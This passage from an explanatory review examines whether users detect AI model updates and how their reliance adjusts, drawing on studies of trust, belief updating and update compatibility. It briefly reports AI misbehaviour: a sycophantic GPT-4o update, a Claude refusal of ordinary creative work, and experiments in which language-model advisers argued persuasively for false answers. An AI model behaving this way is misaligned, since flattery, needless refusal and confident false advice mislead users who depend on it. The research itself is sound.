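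The replacement of GPT-4o drew a much larger reaction. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT's menu when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), 27.2% of posts on that forum during the following week were complaints about the new model, the loss of the old one or missing conversations. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, traced the backlash and a recovery around GPT-5.1 in a collection of 668,000 Reddit posts. These posts are evidence of how people react to a change, but not of whether they can detect one, because OpenAI had announced the new model and its name appeared on the screen.

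Some users in the later campaign to keep GPT-4o did complain about less visible changes. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), about 8% of the posts that could be classified concerned routing, safety mechanisms and other settings that affected the model's behavior. Sorting posts by theme can't show whether the assistant had changed when these users thought it had.

### Noticing style and noticing reliability

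Users who notice a change may still be wrong about what it was. People who depended on GPT-4o for work described its replacement as both less pleasant to work with and less reliable, according to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026). Users can judge pleasantness from how a conversation feels, but not reliability.

In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the popular complaint that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. They ran the same 14 scripted conversations about emotional problems five times with each of three OpenAI models and had an AI judge score 2,100 replies. Empathy scores were nearly identical, at 8.73 out of 10 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. But GPT-5-mini scored higher on recognizing a crisis (9.20 compared with 8.41) and lower on avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 compared with 9.70).

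If these scores are right, users noticed a difference in manner but described it wrongly, and they paid less attention to two changes that mattered for safety. Caution is warranted because the judge was an automated product from the researchers' own company and GPT-5-mini is a smaller version of GPT-5. The empathy scores were also near the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference to show. Users who called the new models "cold" may have meant something the scoring guide did not cover.

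A change in an assistant's manner can be a sign that it has become less reliable, as with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. But a provider can also make an assistant friendlier without affecting its accuracy, or make it less accurate on long contracts without changing its tone.

### Can people tell language models apart?

People may not be able to recognize a model even by its style when its name is hidden. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles* reports that when researchers there tried to tell two models' text apart themselves, they were right only 60% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their software was right 97% of the time with five models to choose from. The researchers were specialists looking for differences, so ordinary users would probably do no better.

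An updated assistant is probably harder to tell from its predecessor than from another company's assistant. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), software told two models from different families apart with over 90% accuracy in nearly every pairing, but reached at most 85.5% for two models from the same family. When it had to choose among all the models in that family, it was right 59.8% of the time. Successive versions of an assistant often come from the same family, although a provider can also give a new version a very different personality.

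Blind comparisons of GPT-4o and GPT-5 are limited evidence of whether users can tell the models apart, because they mostly measured preference. Someone can tell two models apart without preferring either. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* describes a website where visitors chose between unlabeled answers from the two models. A slight majority of those who posted their results preferred GPT-5. Expert raters in *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) ranked the two models about equally for overall quality of advice. Evaluators for Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings of AI, slightly preferred GPT-4o but described the two models as having clearly different personalities.

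The website's creator had told both models to give short, unformatted answers because otherwise it was "too easy to see which one is which". This is an anecdote, but it fits the other evidence. People seem to recognize these models largely by surface features, which a provider can keep the same while changing everything else about the model.

A change during a conversation may be even harder to spot. In *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), a model that took over a conversation from another picked up the first model's style, and automated detectors attributed the new text to the first model. The experiment didn't test human readers, but those who go by style would presumably make the same mistake. Software does well, however, when it can question a model directly. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a method that identified ten out of ten disguised models from one-word answers to fewer than a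 hundred questions.

### Reports of changes that did not happen

Users often complain that a provider has "nerfed" a model, a term from video games for deliberately weakening something. In a typical account, *I used to love Claude* (Grush, 2026), Claude refused to help with a story in which aliens cast doubt on religious claims, then accepted the same prompts in a new conversation. Grush suspected that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards, which is possible, but an unchanged model can also refuse once and comply the next time by chance. Of 168 readers who answered a poll with the article, half said they had noticed Claude pushing back harder at least once, and 39% reported no problems. The poll measured what readers perceived and can't show whether Claude had changed.

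There is good evidence that people can come to judge a model more harshly even though it hasn't changed. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors see answers from two anonymous models. They vote for one answer, call it a tie or say both are bad, and only then learn the models' names. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions were fixed.

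For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. Throughout 2024, the stronger model in each pair won a steady share of the votes that picked a winner, so voters had not become worse at telling good answers from bad ones.

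A change in who was voting can't explain the whole increase, because returning voters became harsher over time. People who started voting later were also harsher from their first vote. Chen and colleagues attribute this to standards rising as better models appeared. Anyone who tracked each model separately would have concluded that 17 of the 18 most frequently judged models were getting worse.

Some of the increase may have other causes. People may have started asking harder questions, which the researchers couldn't fully measure without the text of the prompts, although the increase also appeared for easy prompts in English. A fixed version can also run with a different system prompt, so Chen and colleagues looked separately at models whose answers had stayed about the same length, and found a smaller increase of 1.16 points a month. It is also impossible to tell from the votes whether people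 raised their standards or read more closely. The study shows how a false impression of decline could arise, but not how many people form one, because nobody asked voters whether a model had changed.

Complaints can still be right. The month of complaints about Claude Code in 2026 had three real causes, and Anthropic might have taken longer to find them if users hadn't complained. But confirmed incidents include only the complaints that matched a real change. To measure how well complaints track changes, researchers would also need to count complaints made when nothing had changed and changes that nobody complained about. They would need a provider's complete, dated record of its changes to do this.

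## How does reliance respond after reliability changes?

If an assistant's answers start causing problems after an update, a user may check more of them without suspecting that the assistant has changed. Researchers have tested how quickly people adjust by making an aid more or less reliable partway through an experiment. Most of these experiments used simple aids, such as an automatic controller or a system that gives one-word recommendations, and many measured trust but not reliance.

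### Faults in a simulated plant

Lee and Moray (1992) ran one of the earliest studies of how people respond to changes in an automated system's reliability, using a simulated pasteurization plant. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants operated two pumps and a heater and could set each to automatic or manual control. Trust grew steadily while the system ran at 75% to 80% efficiency, fell when a fault occurred, and recovered soon afterward. From this and later work, *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* concludes that failures lower trust much more than successes raise it.

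In Lee's thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a fault affected trust over several trials rather than all at once, whether the fault was brief or continuous. People's use of the automatic controllers also depended on more than trust. A model that combined trust with operators' self-confidence and individual biases accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in use. A loss of trust may therefore have little effect on how much people use automation if they doubt that they could do better by hand.

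*Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012) examined longer periods of poor performance. Participants operated a robot in difficult scenarios that pushed them to use its autonomy, and its reliability dropped at different points in different scenarios. These drops affected participants' trust and how often and when they switched between modes. Early drops led to different behavior than middle or late ones. But participants' trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance, so it only loosely reflected the robot's reliability.

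Timing also affects how researchers should measure trust. In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (2013), Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues point out that a questionnaire at the end of a run misses changes in trust during the run, and that people tend to give extra weight to what happened first and last. A user's overall opinion of an assistant after an update could be misleading for the same reasons.

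### Aids that get better or worse

Wiegmann, Rich and Zhang (2001) had participants diagnose equipment failures with an aid that was 60%, 80% or 100% reliable in the first half of the experiment and 80% reliable for everyone in the second half. Reliability therefore rose for one group, fell for another and stayed the same for the third. Participants responded to both the rise and the fall, but how often they agreed with the aid did not exactly match their own estimates of its reliability.

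A later online experiment found a clearer difference between improvement and decline. Its 98 participants looked briefly at pictures of blue and orange squares and judged which color covered more area. An automated aid gave its recommendation first. Over 300 pictures, the aid's reliability fell in steps from 100% to 50% for one group and rose from 50% to 100% for the other. Participants knew the aid's accuracy might vary, but nobody told them when it changed or which answers were right.

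Trust started high in the group with the declining aid and fell as the aid got worse. Trust also fell in the group whose aid improved from 50% accuracy, which is no better than guessing, to 100%. In a follow-up in which the aid improved from 70% to 100%, trust rose. Starting at 50% seems to have lowered trust in a way that later success did not reverse.

The difficulty of the pictures may explain part of this. The colors were split 51 to 49, and without feedback, participants could judge the aid mainly by whether it agreed with them. If someone gets 60% of the pictures right, an aid that guesses will agree with them 50% of the time and a perfect aid 60%. That person would see the aid's whole improvement as a ten-point increase in agreement, spread over 300 pictures. Users who can't easily do a task themselves may have the same trouble recognizing that an assistant has improved at it.

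Small declines in reliability can also leave trust unchanged. Yu and colleagues (2017) first gave people a perfect aid, then blocks of 30 trials at 90%, 80% and 70% reliability in random order. Trust fell steadily only in the 70% block.

The largest decline was in a chess experiment by Chong and colleagues, which Liu (2026) reanalyzed in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*. Each of the 100 participants completed 30 trials, in which they chose a move, saw an AI's advice and then made a final choice. After the 20th trial, the quality of the advice dropped from 80% to 20% for one group and rose from 20% to 80% for the other.

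In the group whose AI got worse, 69.6% of final moves were good in the ten trials before the change. The share fell to 20.8% in the next five trials and rose to 32.8% in the last five. Liu also compared each participant's later score with their earlier one, leaving out those whose earlier scores were too low for a useful comparison. Only 4 of the remaining 48 got back to at least 90% of their earlier level. The moves people chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable drop, so the advice probably caused the decline in final moves.

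These scores measure the quality of decisions, which would have fallen even if people had relied on the AI exactly as before. A rough calculation shows how far. Suppose participants followed the AI 81% of the time, whether it was right or wrong, and found a good move 24% of the time when they didn't follow it. Their expected scores would be

*before: 0.81 × 80% + 0.19 × 24% ≈ 69%*

*after: 0.81 × 20% + 0.19 × 24% ≈ 21%*

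These are close to the real scores. The 81% and 24% are guesses chosen to fit those scores, but they show that the sharp initial drop is what one would expect from people who had not yet adjusted at all. The later recovery suggests some adjustment, although five trials are too few to tell where scores would have leveled off.

### When an adviser with a good record is wrong

An assistant that writes in sentences can also defend its wrong answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested the effect of an adviser's past accuracy in four experiments, most of which used a language model as the adviser. Each participant had five discussions with the adviser. To establish its record, it argued for the right answer in all of the first four, two of them or none, depending on the experiment. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

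In the first experiment, participants learned the right answer after every discussion. In 24 cases, an adviser that had been right in all four earlier discussions argued for a false answer in the fifth, which is the closest match to an unannounced decline. The adviser persuaded the participant in 23 of those cases (96%). An adviser that had been right half the time persuaded the participant in 71% of such fifth discussions.

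The adviser could easily sway participants on the fifth question, because it was one of those they had felt least sure about. The researchers estimated that about 40% of participants would have switched answers by chance.

The third experiment made persuasion much harder. The fifth question was now the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The earlier figures for this research come from these discussions.

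| Share of people who adopted the false answer | With feedback on earlier questions | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser had been right four times | 67% | 38% |
| Adviser had been wrong four times | 21% | 48% |

Following the "helpful" adviser was therefore a mistake here. Feedback protected people from an adviser with a bad record, but it seems to have made them more vulnerable to the first error of an adviser with a good one. The researchers did not separately test the difference between 67% and 38%, and each group had only about 50 people. If the difference is real, users who have confirmed for months that an assistant is reliable may be especially easy to mislead just after it gets worse. Without feedback, the difference between the two advisers could easily have been chance.

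Repeated errors reduced reliance when people learned about them, but not to zero. In the first experiment, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded 56% of the people who disagreed with it in the first discussion and 35% in the fourth. That rose to 61% in the fifth, when people were less sure of their own answers. The second experiment was the same but gave no feedback. In its fifth discussion, the adviser that had given four wrong answers in a row persuaded 89% of people, compared with 90% for the adviser that had always been right.

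People without feedback did reject some false answers, particularly when they felt sure of their own. But rejecting an answer did not make them warier of the adviser in later discussions. The researchers suggest that people can be confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. Similarly, a paralegal might correct a wrong payment term in one summary, treat it as a one-off mistake and accept the payment terms in the next.

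Past accuracy also had a larger effect when the adviser was an AI. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people in the fifth discussion if its record was perfect and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. Participants were not told beforehand whether their adviser was a human or an AI, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 guessed correctly afterward.

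One possible reason is that people expect software to behave more consistently than a person, so they treat its record as a better guide. If so, unannounced updates would mislead people by breaking that consistency. The researchers also offer a simpler explanation, which is that human advisers got less credit for right answers because they often explained them badly.

These experiments lasted five short conversations, with an adviser instructed to argue for whichever answer it was given. Participants earned no money for being right. A paralegal has more at stake and more time to learn, but gets less feedback than the participants who adjusted best.

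### How long a good record can delay adjustment

A formula that Biswas and colleagues used as a benchmark for learning shows why a long record can slow people down:

*belief = (S × p + c) ÷ (S + c + f)*

Here *p* is the accuracy the user expects at the start, and *S* is the weight of that expectation, measured as a number of past answers. Since then, the user has seen *c* correct answers and *f* wrong ones. The result is the accuracy the user should now expect.

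Suppose a user expects an assistant to be right 95% of the time and gives this belief the weight of 100 past answers. The provider then changes the assistant without notice, and its true accuracy drops to 70%. After the user has checked 150 new answers, about 105 will have been right, so the expected belief is

*(100 × 0.95 + 105) ÷ (100 + 150) = 200 ÷ 250 = 80%*

Now suppose that the user learns about the change and decides that the old record is worth only 10 answers. The same belief takes 15 checked answers to reach:

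*(10 × 0.95 + 10.5) ÷ (10 + 15) = 20 ÷ 25 = 80%*

| Answers checked since the change | Expected belief, old record worth 100 answers | Expected belief, old record worth 10 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 15 | 91.7% | 80% |
| 50 | 86.7% | 74.2% |
| 150 | 80% | 71.6% |
| 400 | 75% | 70.6% |

In the assembly-line game with Marvin, a user gains 4 cents for accepting a right answer and loses 16 for accepting a wrong one, so accepting is worthwhile only when the assistant is right more than 80% of the time. A user whose estimate of its accuracy falls to 80% would stop accepting. If the assistant is right 70% of the time, each acceptance loses 2 cents on average. If users learn the outcome after every acceptance, one who gives the long record full weight loses about 300 cents before stopping, compared with 30 cents for one who discounts it.

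Only answers whose correctness the user discovers count toward the 150, so a user who makes only occasional checks would take far longer.

Discounting old evidence also has a drawback. If the old record counts as much as 100 answers, one wrong answer lowers a user's estimate of the assistant's reliability from 95% to 94.1%. If it counts as much as 10, the same error lowers the estimate to 86.4%. If the update did not affect this user's work, the user has discarded good evidence and will overreact to chance errors.

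### Where people depart from the formula

The formula describes an ideal learner, and people may not behave this way. Biswas and colleagues compared it with data from 240 people, who each answered 30 questions about grammar, travel planning and images. For each question, participants saw an AI's answer, decided whether to use it and learned whether it was right. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be correct in future.

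This produced 7,200 belief reports, including the 67.3% mentioned earlier that did not change. On average, reports moved about half as far as the formula predicted. Those that moved at all went about 95% as far as predicted. Biswas and colleagues warn that this higher figure does not show that people are nearly ideal learners, because it leaves out everyone who reported no change.

The formula also shows why Biswas and colleagues warn that a user's belief may have changed even when their report has not. If the user in the example checks an answer and finds it correct, the expected belief rises from 95% to 95.05%, a change that almost nobody would report on a scale from 0 to 100. People may also round their ratings or stop adjusting the slider because they are tired.

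Some participants never changed a report within any of the three tasks, even though the feedback they saw was, on average, as surprising as everyone else's. By the end of a task, their reported beliefs were off by an average of 29.5 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for the other participants. It is unclear from the data whether they failed to learn or learned but didn't report it.

Under the formula, a user who expects 95% accuracy should change their belief 19 times as much after a wrong answer as after a right one, because the wrong answer is much more surprising. It can therefore be reasonable for failures to affect trust more than successes, and even for trust to drop sharply after one error. But even after accounting for the size of the surprise, Biswas and colleagues found that people were somewhat less likely to change their report after a right answer than after a wrong one.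 This could be a real bias, or it could arise because beliefs near the top of the scale have little room to rise.

Most importantly for updates, the formula assumes that the assistant's accuracy never changes, so it gives an answer from last year as much weight as one from today. People who give recent answers more weight would adjust faster than the example suggests. Biswas and colleagues included this kind of weighting among the 18 models they compared, but ten questions per task were too few to distinguish most of the models reliably. The AI's reliability also stayed constant within each task, so the data can't show how quickly people discount an old record after an update. The 150 and 15 answers in the example illustrate how much the weight of old evidence can matter, and are not forecasts for real users.

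The formula also tracks only overall accuracy, so it would miss an update that moved errors from one kind of task to another without changing their total.

### Declines and improvements

Under the formula, beliefs adjust at the same rate after a decline, which can lead to over-reliance, as after an improvement, which can lead to under-reliance. A belief moves 15 points toward the true accuracy after 150 checked answers, whether that accuracy has fallen from 95% to 70% or risen from 70% to 95%.

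The effect on behavior is less even, because it depends on when the user's belief about accuracy crosses the point at which accepting answers becomes profitable, which is 80% in Marvin's game. A user who expected 70% accuracy and now has a 95% assistant would reach that point after about 67 checked answers. Until then, the user would miss out on an average of 3 cents an answer, or about 200 cents in total, compared with the 300 cents lost in the opposite case. Outside the game, the two errors also have different kinds of consequences. Over-reliance might result in a client receiving a contract summary that omits the liability cap, whereas under-reliance takes up the paralegal's time.

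Which mistake lasts longer depends partly on what the user checks. In the running example, the paralegal looks up every date, so after an update that makes the dates reliable, each summary would provide new evidence of the change. At ten summaries a day, 67 checks would take about a week and a half of work. The paralegal passes on the payment terms without reading them, so an update that made those unreliable would produce no such evidence, and over-reliance could last for months.

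Distrust lasts longer when it leads people to stop looking at the assistant's answers. A paralegal who gives up on the assistant's dates and goes straight to the contract will never see that the dates have improved. This may be one reason trust is hard to rebuild at work, but it can't explain the color experiment, in which people saw the aid's recommendation every time. There, a bad start seems to have affected how people judged the recommendations.

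The conversations with AI advisers suggest that declines may be the more common problem for assistants, at least among new users. Trust in the language models was high from the first discussion, before the models had any track record, and after that it mostly fell, when people learned of errors. Users who start out trusting an assistant can lose much more trust when it gets worse than they can gain when it improves.

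### Does distrust spread to other tasks?

A user who finds that an update has made an assistant worse at one task may also stop trusting it on tasks that the update did not affect. Some evidence for this comes from older automation. In a study of another simulated plant, Muir and Moray (1996) found that distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to a separate component in the same plant.

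An AI assistant usually looks like one component. The paralegal types every request into the same box, whether it's about dates, payment terms or an email to a client. The assistant may send these requests to different models, but the screen may not show this. By analogy with the plant, distrust would probably spread from one task to the rest, although nobody appears to have tested this with an update to a deployed assistant.

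Distrust can carry over to later cases of the same task. In the speed-dating experiments by Ahn and colleagues, some participants followed the AI's prediction and then learned that their own first prediction had been better. They trusted the AI much less on later couples and often moved their predictions away from its advice.

People who become more resistant to bad advice can also reject more good advice. Liu reanalyzed a study in which 244 people made 24 judgments about art, and the AI was wrong on five of them. Those who did best when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. This compares different people, so it doesn't show what happens when one person becomes more distrustful. But it fits the idea that many people resist errors by discounting the AI in general, without being able to tell which advice is bad.

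Some caution about other tasks is reasonable. If an update has changed the payment terms, it may have changed other parts of the summary too, so the paralegal has reason to give the whole old record less weight. In the formula, this means lowering *S* for the other tasks but not *p*, because there is no evidence yet that those tasks have become less reliable. Suppose the names of the parties had been right 99% of the time. The paralegal should still expect 99%, but hold that belief less firmly. If the old record now counts for only as much as 10 answers, a single wrong name would lower the expected accuracy to 90%. If the next several names are right, the paralegal can go back to accepting them.

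## Why can a more accurate update lead to worse decisions?

A user who knows an assistant well checks the kinds of task it tends to get wrong and accepts the rest. An update can reduce the total number of errors and still add some on tasks the user has stopped checking, and those errors end up in the finished work. The update's fixes bring no benefit at first, because the user was already doing those tasks by hand.

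### The same habit before and after an update

The payoffs in Marvin's game show how large the effect can be. A player earns $0.04 for accepting a right label, loses $0.16 for accepting a wrong one, and earns nothing for computing. Suppose Marvin labels 100 objects and mislabels only the 20 blue squares. A player who knows this computes the blue squares and accepts the other 80 labels, earning 80 × $0.04 = $3.20.

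An update then raises Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Marvin now gets every blue square right, but makes 15 errors among the objects the player accepts. With the same habit, the player earns

*65 × $0.04 − 15 × $0.16 = $0.20*

A player who learns the new error boundary computes those 15 objects and accepts the other 85 labels, earning $3.40. That is 20 cents more than before the update, while a player who has not learned the boundary earns $3.00 less than before. If all 15 errors had been among the blue squares, the old habit would still have earned $3.20.

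| Earnings on 100 objects | Before (80% right) | After, no new errors (85% right) | After, only new errors (85% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player keeps the old habit | $3.20 | $3.20 | $0.20 |
| Player learns the new boundary | – | $3.40 | $3.40 |
| Player accepts everything | $0.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |

A newcomer who accepts everything gains a dollar from either update, but a player who knew the old Marvin perfectly can end up worse off.

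### How compatible is an update?

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, applied the idea to people's habits. Let *h₁* be the old version of an AI system and *h₂* the new one. As before, *m(x)* is true if the user trusts the AI on input *x*. *A(x, u)* is true if *u* is the right action for *x*. An update is *locally compatible* with a user's mental model if, for every *x*,

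*m(x) and A(x, h₁(x)) ⇒ A(x, h₂(x))*

In words, wherever the user trusted the AI and it was right, it is still right. A provider with millions of users can't track what each of them trusts, so Bansal and colleagues also define a stricter condition that leaves out *m*. An update is *globally compatible* if, for every *x*,

*A(x, h₁(x)) ⇒ A(x, h₂(x))*

Such an update is safe for every user's habits, but few real updates would meet the condition. The *compatibility score* measures how close an update comes:

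*C(h₁, h₂) = inputs that both versions get right ÷ inputs that the old version gets right*

The update with no new errors scores 80 ÷ 80 = 1, and the one whose errors are all new scores 65 ÷ 80 = 0.81. An update can therefore preserve about four fifths of the old right answers and still eliminate nearly all of the player's earnings.

The score can't fall much further than that at this accuracy, because the new version can't lose more old right answers than it makes errors. If *a₁* and *a₂* are the two accuracies,

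*C ≥ 1 − (1 − a₂) ÷ a₁*

When an update raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, the share of the old version's correct answers that stay correct can be as low as 0.81, so the example is the worst case. When accuracy rises from 95% to 98%, the minimum share is about 0.98.

An update with a compatibility score of 0.98 can still cause a serious problem for one user. In Bansal and colleagues' example of the doctor who trusts an AI's predictions about elderly patients, the old system is 95% accurate and the new one is 98% accurate. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are elderly, that the old system was right about all of them, and that the new system's 20 errors all concern elderly patients. The compatibility score is 930 ÷ 950 = 0.98, but a fifth of the predictions that the doctor accepts without checking are now wrong.

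### Players whose partner changed

To test whether compatibility matters in practice, Bansal and colleagues had people play 150 rounds with Marvin and raised its accuracy from 80% to 85% at round 75. For one group, the error boundary stayed the same. For the other two, it changed from a combination of two features to three. One of these groups got a compatible update, which introduced no new errors. For example, Marvin might go from failing on blue squares to failing only on small blue squares. The other got an incompatible update, which added errors on objects Marvin used to get right.

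Players did better after the compatible update than they would have done with the old Marvin. They did worse after the incompatible update, even though it made Marvin more accurate. Their performance dropped when that update arrived, then stabilized as they learned the new boundary.

The size of the drop depends on the game's rules. Players lost four times as much for an error as they earned for a right answer, and they had only half the game left to recover. But immediate feedback let them relearn faster than most people could at work.

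The experiment made Marvin incompatible on purpose, but ordinary training can have the same effect. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict whether a convict would reoffend, a hospital patient would die or a borrower would fail to repay. For each task, they used two types of model, training a first version of each on 200 examples and a second on 5,000. The second version was always better at ranking cases by risk, but compatibility scores averaged over 500 runs ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new model failed on 60% of the cases the old one got right.

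A score that low is possible only with weak models. Unless accuracy fell, the first version was right at most 62.5% of the time. The tests show that more training data doesn't guarantee compatibility, but their scores don't reliably predict what happens when a provider updates a modern assistant.

### Right answers that language models lose

Researchers use the term *negative flip* for a case where the old version of a model answers correctly and the new one doesn't. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, trained older and newer models on the same tasks and compared their answers. From Llama 1 to Llama 2, accuracy on a multiple-choice test of language understanding barely changed, from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of all answers went from right to wrong. The new model therefore missed about one in seven of the questions the old one had answered correctly, which gives a compatibility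 score of 0.86. From Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, accuracy rose by about eight points and only 3.1% of answers went from right to wrong. Negative flips were generally more common when the new model was only slightly better.

Echterhoff and colleagues also argue for counting cases where both versions are wrong in different ways, because users may have learned to cope with the old mistake. The paralegal knows that when the assistant gives a wrong date, it is usually the signing date. If the assistant starts giving the date of the last amendment instead, its accuracy hasn't dropped, but what the paralegal learned about its errors no longer applies.

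How someone words a request can determine whether an update helps. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, asked five of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models to label comments as toxic or not, using four different prompts. They treated every pair of models as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and update. OpenAI made one of these updates silently, under the name `gpt-3.5-turbo`. On one dataset, that update reduced accuracy from 76.7% to 67.1% with a simple instruction, but raised it from 73.3% to 77.4% when the prompt also included two examples.

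Overall, 10.9% of individual answers went from right to wrong, including some in nearly every update that improved average accuracy. In a set of GitHub discussions, 90% of these new errors involved toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set. A moderator who had learned to trust the model to catch abuse would have had trouble noticing them.

A single flip may be chance. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, therefore asked small models each of 2,000 questions ten times and looked for changes too large to be explained by random variation. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 points. Behind that small gain, the model became reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. It improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics. Qwen 3 gained 2.8 points over Qwen 2.5 but got worse in law. (The evidence for Qwen's losses is weaker, because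 random shuffling of the version labels could produce as many.)

Cacioli's results also suggest why updates can put experienced users at risk. Among questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly at least 80% of the time, 56% got reliably worse and none got reliably better. These figures exclude questions that both versions always got right, so the true share that got worse is lower. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because a nearly perfect score has little room to rise. But people learn to accept an assistant's work on the tasks where it is nearly perfect, and an update can make its performance on those tasks much worse but only slightly better.

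Users can't run tests like this themselves. Comparing single answers missed 42% of the reliable changes in the Llama pair, and a quarter of the flips it did find were not reliable changes. Repeated sampling requires many more answers. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* used 90,000 to compare GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, asking each model 900 questions 50 times each.

### Updates to recent models

In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama on grading how well a passage answers a search query. They kept the prompts fixed, compared the models' grades with human ones, and found that newer versions were not consistently better.

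When the prompt asked directly for a grade, moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement with the human grades from 55.8% to 35.6% on one dataset and from 60.3% to 38.7% on another. The same update raised agreement on both datasets when the prompt had the model work through a list of questions first.

Yu and colleagues report that the update lost 28.0% of the older model's correct judgments under the direct prompt, but that figure must be a share of all judgments, because agreement fell by at least 20 points, which is already more than a third of what the old model got right. The update therefore lost about half of the old model's correct judgments, for a compatibility score of about 0.5. At the other extreme, only 2.3% of judgments went from right to wrong between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, which were released close together. Returning to an older version also loses correct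 answers: 21.8% of judgments went from right to wrong in going back from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3, compared with 6.7% in the upgrade.

An overall score can also hide a decline in one aspect of behavior. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* used an AI judge to score models on 30 emotional-support scenarios. GPT-5's score for restraint in giving advice fell by 2.44 points (margin of error 1.67 to 3.17), a drop hidden by its overall score. GPT-5.4 recovered most of the loss. GPT-5 was an exception, since most model families in the comparison improved steadily.

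Providers would benefit from being able to predict which answers an update will make worse. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested several possible signals on small open models, including each version's confidence and how far their outputs differed. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, while differences between the versions helped more on harder math and on code. Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of three trials produced a clear net gain, because the old model also failed on requests that the new one would have got right.

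These studies measure how much an update changes which questions a model gets wrong, but none of them observed users. A new error does harm only if someone relies on the wrong answer, so these figures alone don't show how many bad decisions an update would cause.

### Judging a new model by a few answers

After an update, people may also form new habits too quickly. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalize from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its response to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments across 79 kinds of task.

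For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the first answer didn't change people's minds, so the researchers concentrated on pairs where it was more likely to. They then trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when people would change their minds. It predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

A more capable model can be worse in use because of how people generalize from what they see it do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second is more capable, but a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem may reasonably assume that it can also do single-variable calculus, which is easier.

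Suppose there are 100 questions of each type, with Marvin's payoffs. The user gives the first model only the arithmetic and earns $4.00. The same user gives the second model all 300 questions and loses $8.00, because the model gets 200 right and 100 wrong.

Real models had gaps of this kind. After Llama 2 correctly answered an economics question that required a calculation, people were more confident that it could do a simple sum, but it got the sum wrong. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

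Vafa and colleagues compared eight models on how well their performance matched people's predicted expectations. GPT-4 came first for users who would rely on a model when at least 50% confident in it, and it also came first at a threshold of 90%. At 99%, where errors matter most, it came last. But the ranking at 99% is weak evidence, because the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and rest on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on BERT's estimates of what people would think. The examples are more convincing, and they suggest that someone impressed by an updated assistant's first few answers may start relying on it for work it can't do.

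### When is a better version worth relearning?

An obvious objection is that AI models are improving so quickly that lost familiarity hardly matters. The payoffs make it possible to check when this is true. Let *g* be the gain from accepting a right answer and *c* the cost of accepting a wrong one. Let *n* be the share of all tasks on which the new version makes an error that the user's old habit would accept. For a user who knew the old boundary perfectly, the changes in average earnings per task are

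*loss before relearning = (g + c) × n*

*gain after relearning = g × (a₂ − a₁)*

In the worst case of the update from 80% to 85%, the player loses 20 × 0.15 = 3 cents a task before relearning and gains 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 cents a task afterward. It therefore takes 15 tasks after relearning to make up for each task done with the old habit. One player needed 45 rounds to work out that color didn't matter to Marvin's errors. If relearning took that long, breaking even would take another 675 rounds. If the provider released another incompatible update before then, the player would still be behind when the new losses began.

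An update from 80% to 99% has a very different result. Even if every remaining error falls where the player isn't checking, the loss is only 0.2 cents a task during relearning, and the gain afterward is 0.76 cents a task. After 45 rounds of relearning, the player would need 12 more to break even.

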